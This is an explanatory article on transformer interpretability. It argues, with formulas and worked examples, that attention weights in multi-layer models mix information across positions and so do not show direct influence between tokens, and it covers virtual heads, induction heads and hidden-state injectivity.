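# Why attention weights in multi-layer transformers do not show direct influence between tokens

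## What an attention weight measures and what readers take it to mean

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each position in the text, and updates them layer by layer. Attention moves information between positions, and an attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one position's vector counts in the update of another's. In the first layer, the weights show roughly which words influenced which. From the second layer on, the vectors already contain information from several words, so a large weight on one word's position may reflect information that came from a different word. Attention weights are easy to extract and plot, however, and a plot of them looks like a record of which words influenced which, whatever the layer.

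### The parts of a transformer

Transformers work on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Each token occupies a position in the sequence. The position holds a vector that every layer changes, while the token itself stays the same. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. The original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built for machine translation (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017), adds to this embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position. Its base version had vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. BERT-base, which much of the research on attention relies on, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

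The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is that position's hidden state, written $x_i^l$. Each layer takes in the hidden states of the layer below and passes them through an attention sublayer and then a feed-forward sublayer. The attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel, 8 in the original base model and 12 in BERT-base. Every head has its own learned matrices, which turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value:

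$$q_i = x_i^{l-1} W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j^{l-1} W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j^{l-1} W_V$$

The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ compares the query at $i$ with the key at $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a query or key. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The exponentials and the sum below the line make up the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head then uses those shares to combine the values:

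$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

$a_{ij}$ is the share of the head's weighted sum at position $i$ that comes from the value vector at position $j$. By convention the weight runs "from" $i$ "to" $j$, although information moves from $j$ to $i$. The query and keys determine where a head draws from, while the value and an output matrix $W_O$, which maps the result back to full size, determine what it passes on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these two operations are completely separable, and an attention weight belongs only to the first.

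The rest of the layer follows in two steps, given here in the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h o_i^h W_O^h, \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The first step adds the outputs of all heads $h$ to the position's previous hidden state. This addition is the residual connection, and it carries the position's earlier content forward. The second step applies the feed-forward sublayer, which multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. This sublayer also has a residual connection.

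The formulas leave out normalisation, which rescales vectors to keep training stable. The usual version subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues placed it after each sublayer, while current models place it before. Some, such as Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction. Normalisation and the feed-forward sublayer act on one position at a time, so attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Anything a hidden state contains about other tokens arrived through attention in that layer or an earlier one.

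Transformers differ in which positions a head may draw on. In BERT and similar models, every position can draw on every other. These models learn to fill in hidden words, so *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls them masked models, and it notes that some studies call them bidirectional. Autoregressive models, such as the GPT series, learn to predict the next token and must not use later ones. They add minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Tokens still mix under this causal mask. After one layer, position $j$ can hold information from all tokens up to and including its own, and only the first position is certain to hold information from its own token alone.

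### How people draw and read attention maps

An attention map shows all the weights of one head, in one layer, on one text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes one common format, a grid in which each row is a position being updated, each column is a position it draws on, and a bright cell means a large weight. Each row sums to 1. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) uses the other common format, which shows the text twice, side by side, and joins the two copies with lines that are thicker for larger weights. Both formats usually label the positions with the input tokens.

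The labels lead readers to interpret a weight as "this word attends to that word", an interpretation that dates back to the original transformer paper. Vaswani and colleagues ended that paper with pictures of attention in the fifth of six layers. In one, several heads have large weights from "making" to the distant words "more difficult", and the caption describes this as attention following a long-distance dependency of the verb. Two years later, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) said that a weight has a clear meaning, namely "how much a particular word will be weighted" in computing the next representation of the current word.

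Clark and colleagues also tested whether attention weights match grammatical relations. They treated the word that received the most weight as a head's prediction, and compared the predictions with a corpus annotated by linguists. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they summed the weights going to the pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. For direct objects, the prediction from head 10 in layer 8 was the correct verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always chooses the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left. This is good evidence that some heads' weights match grammatical relations, but it doesn't show what the vector at the verb's position contained after seven layers of attention.

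Visualising attention maps has since become a standard way to explain what a model does, according to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026). Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, originally planned to use the method to study how language models represent categories, for instance by looking at the weights between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They came to think that the method depends on two assumptions its users seldom state: that the hidden state at a position still corresponds to the token that entered there, and that weights show the flow of meaningful content through the network. When they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, the maps still looked linguistically structured. They report this without figures, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason not to treat a structured-looking map as confirmation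 of this reading of the weights.

The first assumption is the one that matters here, and it comes from the column labels. A column labeled "cabinets" is named after an input token, but the attention head receives a value vector computed from the hidden state at that position, after any earlier layers have added to it. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling these vectors embeddings partly because they believe some of the dimensions are often devoted to tokens other than the one at that position.

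The assumption has some support, since the residual connection carries the original embedding forward and researchers can usually identify the original token from a later hidden state. But that state may also contain a lot of other information.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that attention runs between mixtures of several words, and listed twelve papers, including Vaswani's and Clark's, that had treated it as running between individual words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) argued in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that this mixing makes the weights unreliable as explanations, and proposed two ways of tracing them back to the input.

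### What a weight on "cabinets" can mean

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to decide whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, given a sentence cut off just before it. In one of their examples, "the key to the cabinets", the right answer is singular because the subject is "key", but the plural "cabinets" is closer to the verb and can lead the model to the wrong answer. At the level of input tokens, they are confident that attention to "key" helps the model and attention to "cabinets" does not.

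Suppose an attention map from the fourth layer of such a model shows a large weight from the position that produces the answer to the position of "cabinets". Readers would commonly take this to mean that the model is using the wrong noun, and would expect it to answer "plural". They may be right, since the value vector at that position may consist mostly of information from "cabinets" itself, including that it is plural.

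A head in the second layer may also have copied the grammatical number of "key" into the position of "cabinets". The large weight on "cabinets" then brings in the singular, and the model gets the answer right using information from the position of the noun that was supposed to mislead it. This is plausible, because Elhage and colleagues often found heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, in models slightly larger than the ones their paper analyzes in detail.

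The earlier copying can also affect the weight itself. Suppose the position of "cabinets" took in information from "key" indicating that "cabinets" belongs to a phrase attached to another noun, and this information is reflected in the position's key vector. The fourth-layer head may give the position a large weight because that vector matches the head's query, even though the value it passes on is largely about cabinets. The token "key" has then affected where the head attends, but little of its content is passed on. The same can happen through the query, since the position that produces the answer has also taken in information from other tokens.

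The attention map looks the same in each case. A small weight on "key" is also inconclusive, because the word's grammatical number may have reached the answer through another position.

In an autoregressive model, the position of "cabinets" can take in information from "key", which comes before it, but not the reverse. Abnar and Zuidema's model had no causal mask, so information could be copied in both directions.

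### Direct, indirect and total influence

In the example, the question is which route an effect takes. The total influence of a token A on the hidden state at another position C, in a later layer, is the change in that state when we replace A with another token, say "key" with "keys", and rerun the whole model so that the hidden states at all positions can change.

The direct influence is the part that reaches C from A's position without passing through a third position. We can isolate it by letting C receive the changed vectors from A's position while every other position keeps its vectors from the original run. The indirect influence passes through one or more positions in between. We can isolate it by letting those positions respond to the swap while C still receives the original vectors from A's position. The two parts need not add up to the total, because the softmax and the feed-forward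 sublayer are nonlinear.

Ferrando and colleagues describe such interventions on a model's components under the name path patching. For example, they distinguish a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through a feed-forward sublayer. The definitions above instead divide the routes by position. A feed-forward sublayer at A's or C's position is part of the direct route, since it involves no third position.

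The entry in row C and column A covers one head in one layer. Readers usually take it to show the direct influence of token A on position C, but that influence can run through any head in any layer. Mixing causes a more serious problem, because whatever information an earlier layer moved from token B to A's position also passes to C under the same weight. The entry therefore combines B's indirect influence with A's direct influence, and a reader can't separate the two from the weight alone.

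Some readers go further and take the entry as a measure of how much a token contributed to the model's final answer, which is closer to total influence. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of image models, uses attention maps in one experiment as an easily computed substitute for its own influence scores. But it advises against replacing the scores with attention maps, because information from different tokens mixes progressively across layers and the weights therefore don't reliably reflect what each token contributes. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also starts with attention patterns, because they are the easiest evidence to obtain, but uses interventions to establish what the output depends on.

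Elhage and colleagues, who studied small transformers without feed-forward sublayers, consider the common reading sound for a head that acts in isolation. It fails when an earlier head's output feeds into the query, key or value of a later one. How often that matters is an empirical question, but they found cases in two-layer models where it seemed to matter a great deal.

### Two other faults

Alongside mixing, critics of attention weights often raise two other problems, which have different causes and need different remedies. First, a weight does not reflect the vector it multiplies. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, a weight of 0.8 on a value vector close to zero passes on almost nothing. Two large value vectors pointing in opposite directions can also cancel each other. Second, the weights that produce a given output need not be unique. Brunner and colleagues proved that once a text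 is longer than the number of components in a head's value vectors, which is 64 in BERT-base, infinitely many sets of weights can produce exactly the same output.

Both faults can occur in a single-layer transformer, where the value vectors come straight from the input tokens and no mixing across layers is possible. Mixing can also occur without either fault. A head in the fourth layer could have value vectors of equal length and only one possible set of weights, and its large weight on "cabinets" might still bring in the grammatical number of "key".

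## The algebra of two layers: one matrix entry, several routes

Attention weights can already be misleading in a two-layer transformer, whose whole computation is short enough to write on one line. The derivation below follows Elhage and colleagues in leaving out feed-forward sublayers and normalisation.

### Expanding the output into paths

Let $X_0$ be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the input tokens, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ hold the hidden states after layers 1 and 2. Give each layer a single head for now. $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the attention maps of the two heads, with one row for each receiving position. Each head also has a value-output map $M = W_V W_O$, which turns a hidden state into the vector that the head would add to another position if it gave this one all its weight. The two layers are then

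$$X_1 = X_0 + P_1 X_0 M_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + P_2 X_1 M_2$$

Multiplying by $P$ on the left mixes positions. Multiplying by $M$ on the right changes each position's vector separately.

The attention maps themselves depend on the text, which makes the model nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment: run the model once and record its attention maps, then run it again with the recorded maps in place of new ones. In the second run the output is a linear function of the embeddings, and substituting the first equation into the second gives

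$$X_2 = X_0 + P_1 X_0 M_1 + P_2 X_0 M_2 + P_2 P_1 X_0 M_1 M_2$$

Each term is a path from the input to the output. $X_0$ is the direct path, where a token's embedding stays at its own position and passes through no head. The terms with a single $P$ go through one head, in layer 1 or in layer 2. The last term goes through both, because the head in layer 2 moves information that the head in layer 1 had already moved. A final matrix turns each row of $X_2$ into logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. That step is linear too, so the logits split into the same four parts.

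The two-head term has the form of an ordinary head, with $P_2 P_1$ as its attention map and $M_1 M_2$ as its value-output map. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its weight from position C to position A is

$$(P_2 P_1)_{CA} = \sum_k (P_2)_{Ck} \, (P_1)_{kA}$$

where $k$ runs over every position at which the information could have stopped on the way. The rows of this product add up to 1, as those of a real attention map do, but it is not among the maps that a plotting tool extracts from the model. Suppose both heads always attend to the previous token. The virtual head then attends two tokens back, although neither real map has any weight there. Elhage and colleagues often found heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do that job.

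With $H$ heads in each layer there are $1 + 2H + H^2$ paths, so a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169, of which 144 go through two heads. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had derived the same expansion for any depth earlier that year in *Attention is not all you need*. In each of $L$ layers, a path either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer, so there are $(H+1)^L$ paths. A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, like BERT-base, has about 23 trillion, counting only attention.

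### Three tokens, worked in full

Take a text of three tokens, A, B and C, with embeddings $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. In layer 1, position B gives a weight of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to itself, while A and C attend only to themselves. In layer 2, position C gives 0.9 to B, 0.05 to A and 0.05 to itself:

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{row C of } P_2 = (0.05,\; 0.9,\; 0.05)$$

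Assume that both value-output maps are the identity, so that the heads pass vectors on unchanged. The layer-1 head adds $\mathbf{a}$ to position A, $0.8\mathbf{a} + 0.2\mathbf{b}$ to position B and $\mathbf{c}$ to position C. The residual connection keeps what was there before, so the hidden states become $2\mathbf{a}$, $0.8\mathbf{a} + 1.2\mathbf{b}$ and $2\mathbf{c}$. The layer-2 head then produces, at position C,

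$$0.05\,(2\mathbf{a}) + 0.9\,(0.8\mathbf{a} + 1.2\mathbf{b}) + 0.05\,(2\mathbf{c}) = 0.82\mathbf{a} + 1.08\mathbf{b} + 0.10\mathbf{c}$$

The coefficients add up to 2, so A supplies 41% of the head's output, B 54% and C 5%. The attention map gives A 5% and B 90%, so reading that row as each token's contribution underestimates A by a factor of about eight.

Of A's 0.82, only 0.10 came from A's own position, and 0.72 came through B. Since 0.10 is 5% of the total, the entry for A correctly shows what arrived directly from A's position in this layer. B's entry is misleading, because 40% of the information carried with its weight of 0.9 is from A.

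The figure of 41% depends on the assumption about the value-output maps. Suppose each hidden state has two halves, where the first holds the token's own embedding and the second starts at zero. The layer-1 head averages the first halves of the hidden states it attends to, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the second half of the receiving position's state. After layer 1, position B holds $\mathbf{b}$ in its first half and $0.8\mathbf{a} + 0.2\mathbf{b}$ in its second. The value-output map of the layer-2 head can use either half or both.

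| What the layer-2 head picks up | Its output at C | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original embeddings | $0.05\mathbf{a} + 0.90\mathbf{b} + 0.05\mathbf{c}$ | 5% |
| The sum of both halves | $0.82\mathbf{a} + 1.08\mathbf{b} + 0.10\mathbf{c}$ | 41% |
| Only what layer 1's attention added | $0.77\mathbf{a} + 0.18\mathbf{b} + 0.05\mathbf{c}$ | 77% |

The 0.77 is the entry of $P_2 P_1$ for C and A, the sum of $0.9 \times 0.8$ through B and $0.05 \times 1$ from A's own position. $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the same in all three rows of the table, so even someone with both layers' attention maps couldn't tell whether A supplied 5%, 41% or 77%.

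The extreme rows are not far-fetched. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head typically works with between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the hidden state has, so two heads can easily use separate parts of it and have nothing to do with each other. In between, everything depends on how strongly the layer-2 head responds to what layer 1 added, relative to the original embeddings. If that ratio is $g$, A's share is

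$$\frac{0.05 + 0.77g}{1 + g}$$

and A overtakes B once $g$ exceeds about 1.44. The ratio can also be negative. At $g = -1$ the output is $-0.72\mathbf{a} + 0.72\mathbf{b}$, so that A's embedding counts against whatever the output would otherwise support. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that delete information from the hidden state by adding its negative, so negative contributions probably occur in practice.

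In a trained model, $M_2$ and $M_1 M_2$ are different matrices, so the part of $\mathbf{a}$ that arrives directly and the part that arrives through B usually point in different directions. Calculating A's share therefore requires choosing how to measure the sizes of the two parts before adding them. Attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's method of multiplying attention maps across layers, does not require this choice because it assumes one fixed mixture everywhere. In this example, it would assign A 20.5% of C's final hidden state.

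*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder method, tracking only which input positions a hidden state could still have information about, not how much. Each position starts with a set containing just itself. In the most common case, each layer then expands a position's set by adding the whole set of the position that each head weights most heavily. Here B's set becomes {A, B} after layer 1 and C's becomes {A, B, C} after layer 2. A enters C's set through B, not through its own entry of 0.05.

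### How much trained models use the two-head path

The algebra permits any of these outcomes, so finding out which ones occur takes experiments. Elhage and colleagues measured how much the two-head terms contributed to the predictions of one of their two-layer models. They recorded the attention maps, ran the model again with those maps fixed, and saved each head's output without adding it to the hidden states. In a further run they inserted the saved outputs, so that every head received only the original embeddings plus the contributions of paths through a single head. Comparing the prediction error between runs isolates the effect of each path length. The two-head terms had a rather small effect in that model, but they expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where the number of virtual heads grows much faster than the number of real heads.

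Dong and colleagues found something similar in six-layer models they trained to memorise sequences, sort letters and find the outline of a set of points. They randomly sampled paths of a given length and had the model predict from those paths alone. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while the longest paths did little better than guessing. Random sampling could miss a few very important long paths. Also, a path through a single late head still uses that head's attention map, which the model computed from everything in the layers below.

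In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) found the opposite in a very small model. The task repeats one of two names, and the correct answer is the name that occurs once, so the answer to "John Mary Mary" is "John". The model had two layers with one head each, vectors of eight numbers, and six possible names. Adhikari subtracted layer 1's output from the input to layer 2's values, leaving the queries and keys unchanged. This removed only the two-head term, and accuracy fell by about 93%.

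The same study shows why you can't tell from an attention map alone whether one token directly influences another. A one-layer model with two heads also solved the task perfectly. At the answer position, the attention map of one of this model's heads looks almost the same as the layer-2 map of the two-layer model. But the one-layer model applies these weights to vectors that come straight from the tokens, while the two-layer model applies them to vectors that have already absorbed information from other names, and it fails without that information.

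These models are small, and Adhikari's performed only one artificial task, so the results don't establish how much the two-head paths contribute in a large language model. They do show that the contribution varies between models, from almost nothing to nearly everything.

### When earlier information sets the weight

So far the attention maps were given, and the only question was what passes under them. But layer 2 computes its map from hidden states that layer 1 has already changed. Write the hidden state at position $i$ as $e_i + u_i$, where $e_i$ is the embedding and $u_i$ is what the layer-1 head added. With $W = W_Q W_K^\top$, and leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score that decides how much $i$ attends to $j$ is

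$$(e_i + u_i)\, W \,(e_j + u_j)^\top = e_i W e_j^\top + e_i W u_j^\top + u_i W e_j^\top + u_i W u_j^\top$$

Only $e_i W e_j^\top$ compares the two tokens whose labels appear on the attention map. The other three terms involve information that one or both positions received in layer 1, possibly from other positions. With 12 heads in layer 1, a single score has 169 terms.

Elhage and colleagues call a later head's use of an earlier head's output "composition", and they distinguish three kinds by where the output enters. In value composition it enters the value, which produces the virtual heads. In key composition it enters the key of the position that receives attention ($e_i W u_j^\top$), and in query composition it enters the query of the position that attends ($u_i W e_j^\top$). The last term, $u_i W u_j^\top$, needs both key and query composition. All three kinds also occur in pretrained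 models. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes one chain in which a head that detects duplicates feeds the values of an "inhibition" head, which alters the queries of a head that copies names.

Value composition reduces to a product of attention maps, but key and query composition do not. The product $P_2 P_1$ uses the entries of $P_2$ but can't be used to determine why they have those values. Adhikari reports that in a two-layer model, removing layer 1's output from the queries alone eliminated about 100% of the accuracy, and removing it from the keys alone eliminated about 27%. In both cases the values still contained everything layer 1 had added.

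One theoretical reason to expect models to use these routes is that they can reduce the number of parameters a task requires. Yu and colleagues consider the task of finding the pair of tokens in a text that gives the smallest value of a certain function. In layer 1 of a two-layer transformer, each position can find its best partner, and layer 2 can then find the best of those pairs. They proved that two layers with one head each can do this to a precision of $\varepsilon$ with a number of parameters that grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. A single layer needs at least $1/\varepsilon^k$ parameters, where $k$ grows with the length of the text. Two layers need fewer because layer 2 can choose a position based on the information it absorbed from its partner in layer 1.

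### The induction head

The best-understood case of key composition is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head raises the probability that "B" comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it as a head that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, this behaviour can't come from learned associations between words that tend to go together.

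The computation has three steps.

1. In layer 1, a head that always attends to the previous token copies information about A into the position of B. The position of B now holds B's own embedding and a note, in a different part of the vector, that A came before it.
2. In layer 2, the query at the second A comes from A's own embedding. The keys come from the notes. The key at B matches the query, so B's position gets a high weight.
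3. The value at B comes from B's own embedding, and the head passes it on, which raises the logit of B.

A token that receives little attention can still determine how much another token receives. Take the text "S A B C A", where S is a marker that opens every text, and suppose that a match between query and key scores 5 and everything else scores 0. At the last position, B gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 4)$, or 97%, and the first A gets 0.7%. If we replace the first A with another token, D, the note at B's position changes from "A came before" to "D came before", nothing matches, and all five positions get 20%. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, B's weight would fall even further, because the heads attend to the first position when they find no match.

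The first A has a large indirect influence on the last position through B, yet almost none of its content reaches that position. Someone who reads the layer-2 map as "the model predicted B because it attended to B" is right about where the content came from but misses the first A's role in causing that attention. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about the layer-1 map. On its own, it shows a head that always attends one token back, and a reader can't tell from it what that attention is for.

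Multiplying the maps does not fix this. Since B attends fully to A in layer 1, the entry of $P_2 P_1$ for the last position and the first A is 97%. The first A does matter, but this large entry is wrong as a measure of the content passed to the last position, because the layer-2 head's value map ignores the note. The product would be the same if the head passed on A and predicted "A".

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, explain why the information has to move in this direction. The last position can find the earlier A, which matches it, but it can't get B from there because the causal mask keeps A's position from taking in later tokens. B's position must therefore take in A first, even if A doesn't help predict what follows B.

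They then built an attention head that doesn't need the first layer. Its key at each position is an adjustable mixture of that position's own key and the previous position's key, and its value is a similar mixture. The head performs induction when it takes the key entirely from the previous token and the value entirely from the current one. In their experiments, a single layer of these heads learned induction perfectly, as did two ordinary layers, while one ordinary layer struggled. This is good evidence that layer 1's job is to put A into the key at B's position.

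Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied which of the possible routes training selects. In their task, the model receives pairs of items and labels and must then predict the label of one of the items. They simplified a two-layer model so that each path has its own part of the hidden state, and proved that, under idealised training, its weights reduce to 19 adjustable numbers. Four of these set how strongly the output uses the direct path, the layer-1 head, the layer-2 head and the two-head path, which are the four terms of the expansion above. Twelve others set which parts of the query and key are compared in layer 2.

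After training, only three of the 19 numbers were large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it in layer 1. The second makes layer 2 compare the query item's embedding with the information each label's position received in layer 1, which is key composition. The third makes the output use the layer-2 head alone. The number for the two-head path stayed small. The information layer 1 moved therefore affected the answer almost entirely through the attention weights, and an analysis restricted to content would have found almost no effect. When Muşat and colleagues trained a model with just these three numbers and fixed the rest at zero, it learned the task in nearly the same way and slightly faster.

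Query composition also contributes when the current token is hidden. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied small diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked positions in any order. Every masked position starts with the same embedding, so its query can't look for a specific match until layer 1 has copied in a neighbouring token. They split the layer-2 scores into terms like those in the equation above. In all six models, the largest term for each induction head was the one in which the same layer-1 head supplied both the query and the key. It added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and no other term reached 2.4. Adding 8.3 to a position's score multiplies its weight by about 4,000 before normalisation. The attention map in these models shows a masked position attending to a token elsewhere in the text, but doesn't show that this happens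 because their neighbours match.

It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Olsson and colleagues consider their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but largely correlational for large ones. Elhage and colleagues corrected their account of a two-layer model after finding a bug in their code. Two of its induction heads also depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so describing the mechanism as a pair of heads was a simplification even there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex with more layers and feed-forward sublayers. In a larger model described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, induction heads occur in all layers, but those in later layers match text that is similar rather than identical. The attention weight for such a match still depends on what a position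 has absorbed, but that is harder to specify.

### What the sums leave out

The path expansion is exact only while the attention maps stay frozen. In the induction example, replacing the first A with D while the maps are frozen changes only the 0.7% of the output that came from A's own position. If the model recomputes its maps, nearly all of the output changes. Elhage and colleagues point out a related problem with methods that rely on small changes. When a weight is already close to 1, the softmax barely responds to a slight change in the key, so the token that put the information in the key looks unimportant.

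Even an analysis that includes the scores can't divide a weight neatly among its causes, because the softmax applies an exponential to the sum of a score's four terms. Suppose the 5 points in the induction example came from two sources of 2.5 each. B's weight is 20% with neither source, 75% with one, and 97% with both. Whichever source is added first seems to contribute 55 percentage points and the other 22, though both add equally to the score. A weight also depends on the scores of all other positions, so it can fall without any change in the two vectors it connects.

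Normalisation causes a milder problem. Most of it is linear, and one can absorb it into the neighbouring matrices. The exception is the division by the standard deviation of the position's vector, which depends on everything in that vector. If a head adds a long vector unrelated to A or B to B's position, the division shrinks the information about both that the position already holds. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a reweighting of all the paths through a given normalisation step, and acknowledge that it makes paths through different layers hard to compare. Catruna and Radoi removed the difficulty by replacing the standard deviation with a constant and briefly retraining their two-layer models. The models predicted text about as well as before, although their induction scores changed somewhat.

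Feed-forward sublayers are the more serious omission, since they hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. A unit in one of these sublayers might output the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, and zero otherwise. In the three-token example, position B supplies this unit with 0.8 from A and 1.2 from B, so it outputs 0.5. Removing either part reduces the output to zero. By this test, each token is responsible for the whole 0.5, and there is no correct way to say what fraction belongs to A.

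Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, force the contributions to add up. They freeze the attention weights and the activations of the feed-forward units, then trace credit for a prediction back to the input tokens through values, keys and queries. The algebra doesn't determine how to divide credit between supplying content and setting a weight, so they give each of the three routes a third. They report that their results are stable under other choices. But this credit describes one run of the model, and it can differ from the effect of an intervention. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts with the task removed. The components that earlier interventions had identified as important for the task lost most of their credit on those controls. Both groups scored high when the task was present, so Chen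 and colleagues could tell them apart only by comparing prompts.

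## Measurements of how much a hidden state mixes

How much information a hidden state holds about other tokens depends on how small a trace of a token counts. If any trace counts, the state at a position in an autoregressive model holds information about every token up to that point. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at their last position. The causal mask keeps later tokens out, so the state at any position B is the same as if the text ended at B. In principle, that state therefore determines the whole text up to and including B.

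It is harder to say how large each token's share is, because the available methods count different things.

### Why different prompts give different states

The proof treats the hidden state as a function of the model's parameters. For two different prompts, $h(\theta)$ is the squared distance between their last hidden states when the model has parameters $\theta$. The prompts have the same last hidden state when $h(\theta) = 0$.

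1. Every part of the model, including the softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions, is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. So is $h$. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero, just as a random point on a sheet of paper never falls exactly on a given line.
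2. One choice of parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out that $h$ is zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the model can simply pass on that token's embedding. If they differ earlier, one attention head can give almost all its weight to the first position where they do.
3. Random initialisation therefore avoids collisions with probability one. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, this holds for all pairs at once.
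4. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. Collisions still have probability zero after any finite number of steps.

The theorem is about the last layer. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended it to each layer separately, provided that no pair of prompts collides under all possible parameters. Both results assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two within a millionth of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Von Strauss found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models either, even with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced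 a few, mostly in deeper layers. The distance per differing token shrank as texts grew longer for the pairs that were hardest to separate.

However, the theorem holds even for an untrained model with random weights, and a difference of 0.001 satisfies it as well as a complete change. In the three-token example, C's state depends on A whether A supplies 5%, 41% or 77% of the head's output.

### Recovering a text from its hidden states

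Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a text from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps this token and repeats the search at the next position. A text of $T$ tokens takes at most $T$ times the vocabulary size in trials, and the algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. In GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

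The search works because it considers only real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that if the input can be any set of vectors, an input that reproduces the model's output may not resemble the original text at all.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, search among arbitrary vectors. At each position, they use gradient descent to adjust a vector until GPT-2 produces approximately the observed last-layer state, then test the real tokens closest to that vector. This method recovered 66.9% of 10-token web prompts without any error, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidates. Most failures were common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. SIPIT made no errors on the same kind of prompt and was 27 to 47 times faster,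 so the gradient method is mainly useful for showing where and why a search goes wrong.

Both methods recover the prompt one token at a time, using each hidden state to identify only the token at its own position once all earlier tokens are known. Neither reads token A out of the state at B. Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery of a whole text from its last state to future work. Mixing shows up only indirectly in these experiments, when the search gets an earlier token wrong. Słowikowski and Majewski found that the mismatch then spreads to every later position, and by the end of the text the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than after a correct recovery.

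Information that a search can recover from a hidden state may not matter to the model. An attention head in GPT-2 small reduces a hidden state of 768 numbers to a value vector of 64, and may discard the information that distinguishes one earlier token from another. Only interventions can establish whether the model uses a particular piece of information. Nikolaou and colleagues consider injectivity a sound basis for studying what hidden states encode. But it is also a reason for caution when reading attention maps, because if every state contains a trace of every earlier token, finding such a trace is not evidence that it influenced anything.

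### Shares and identities in BERT

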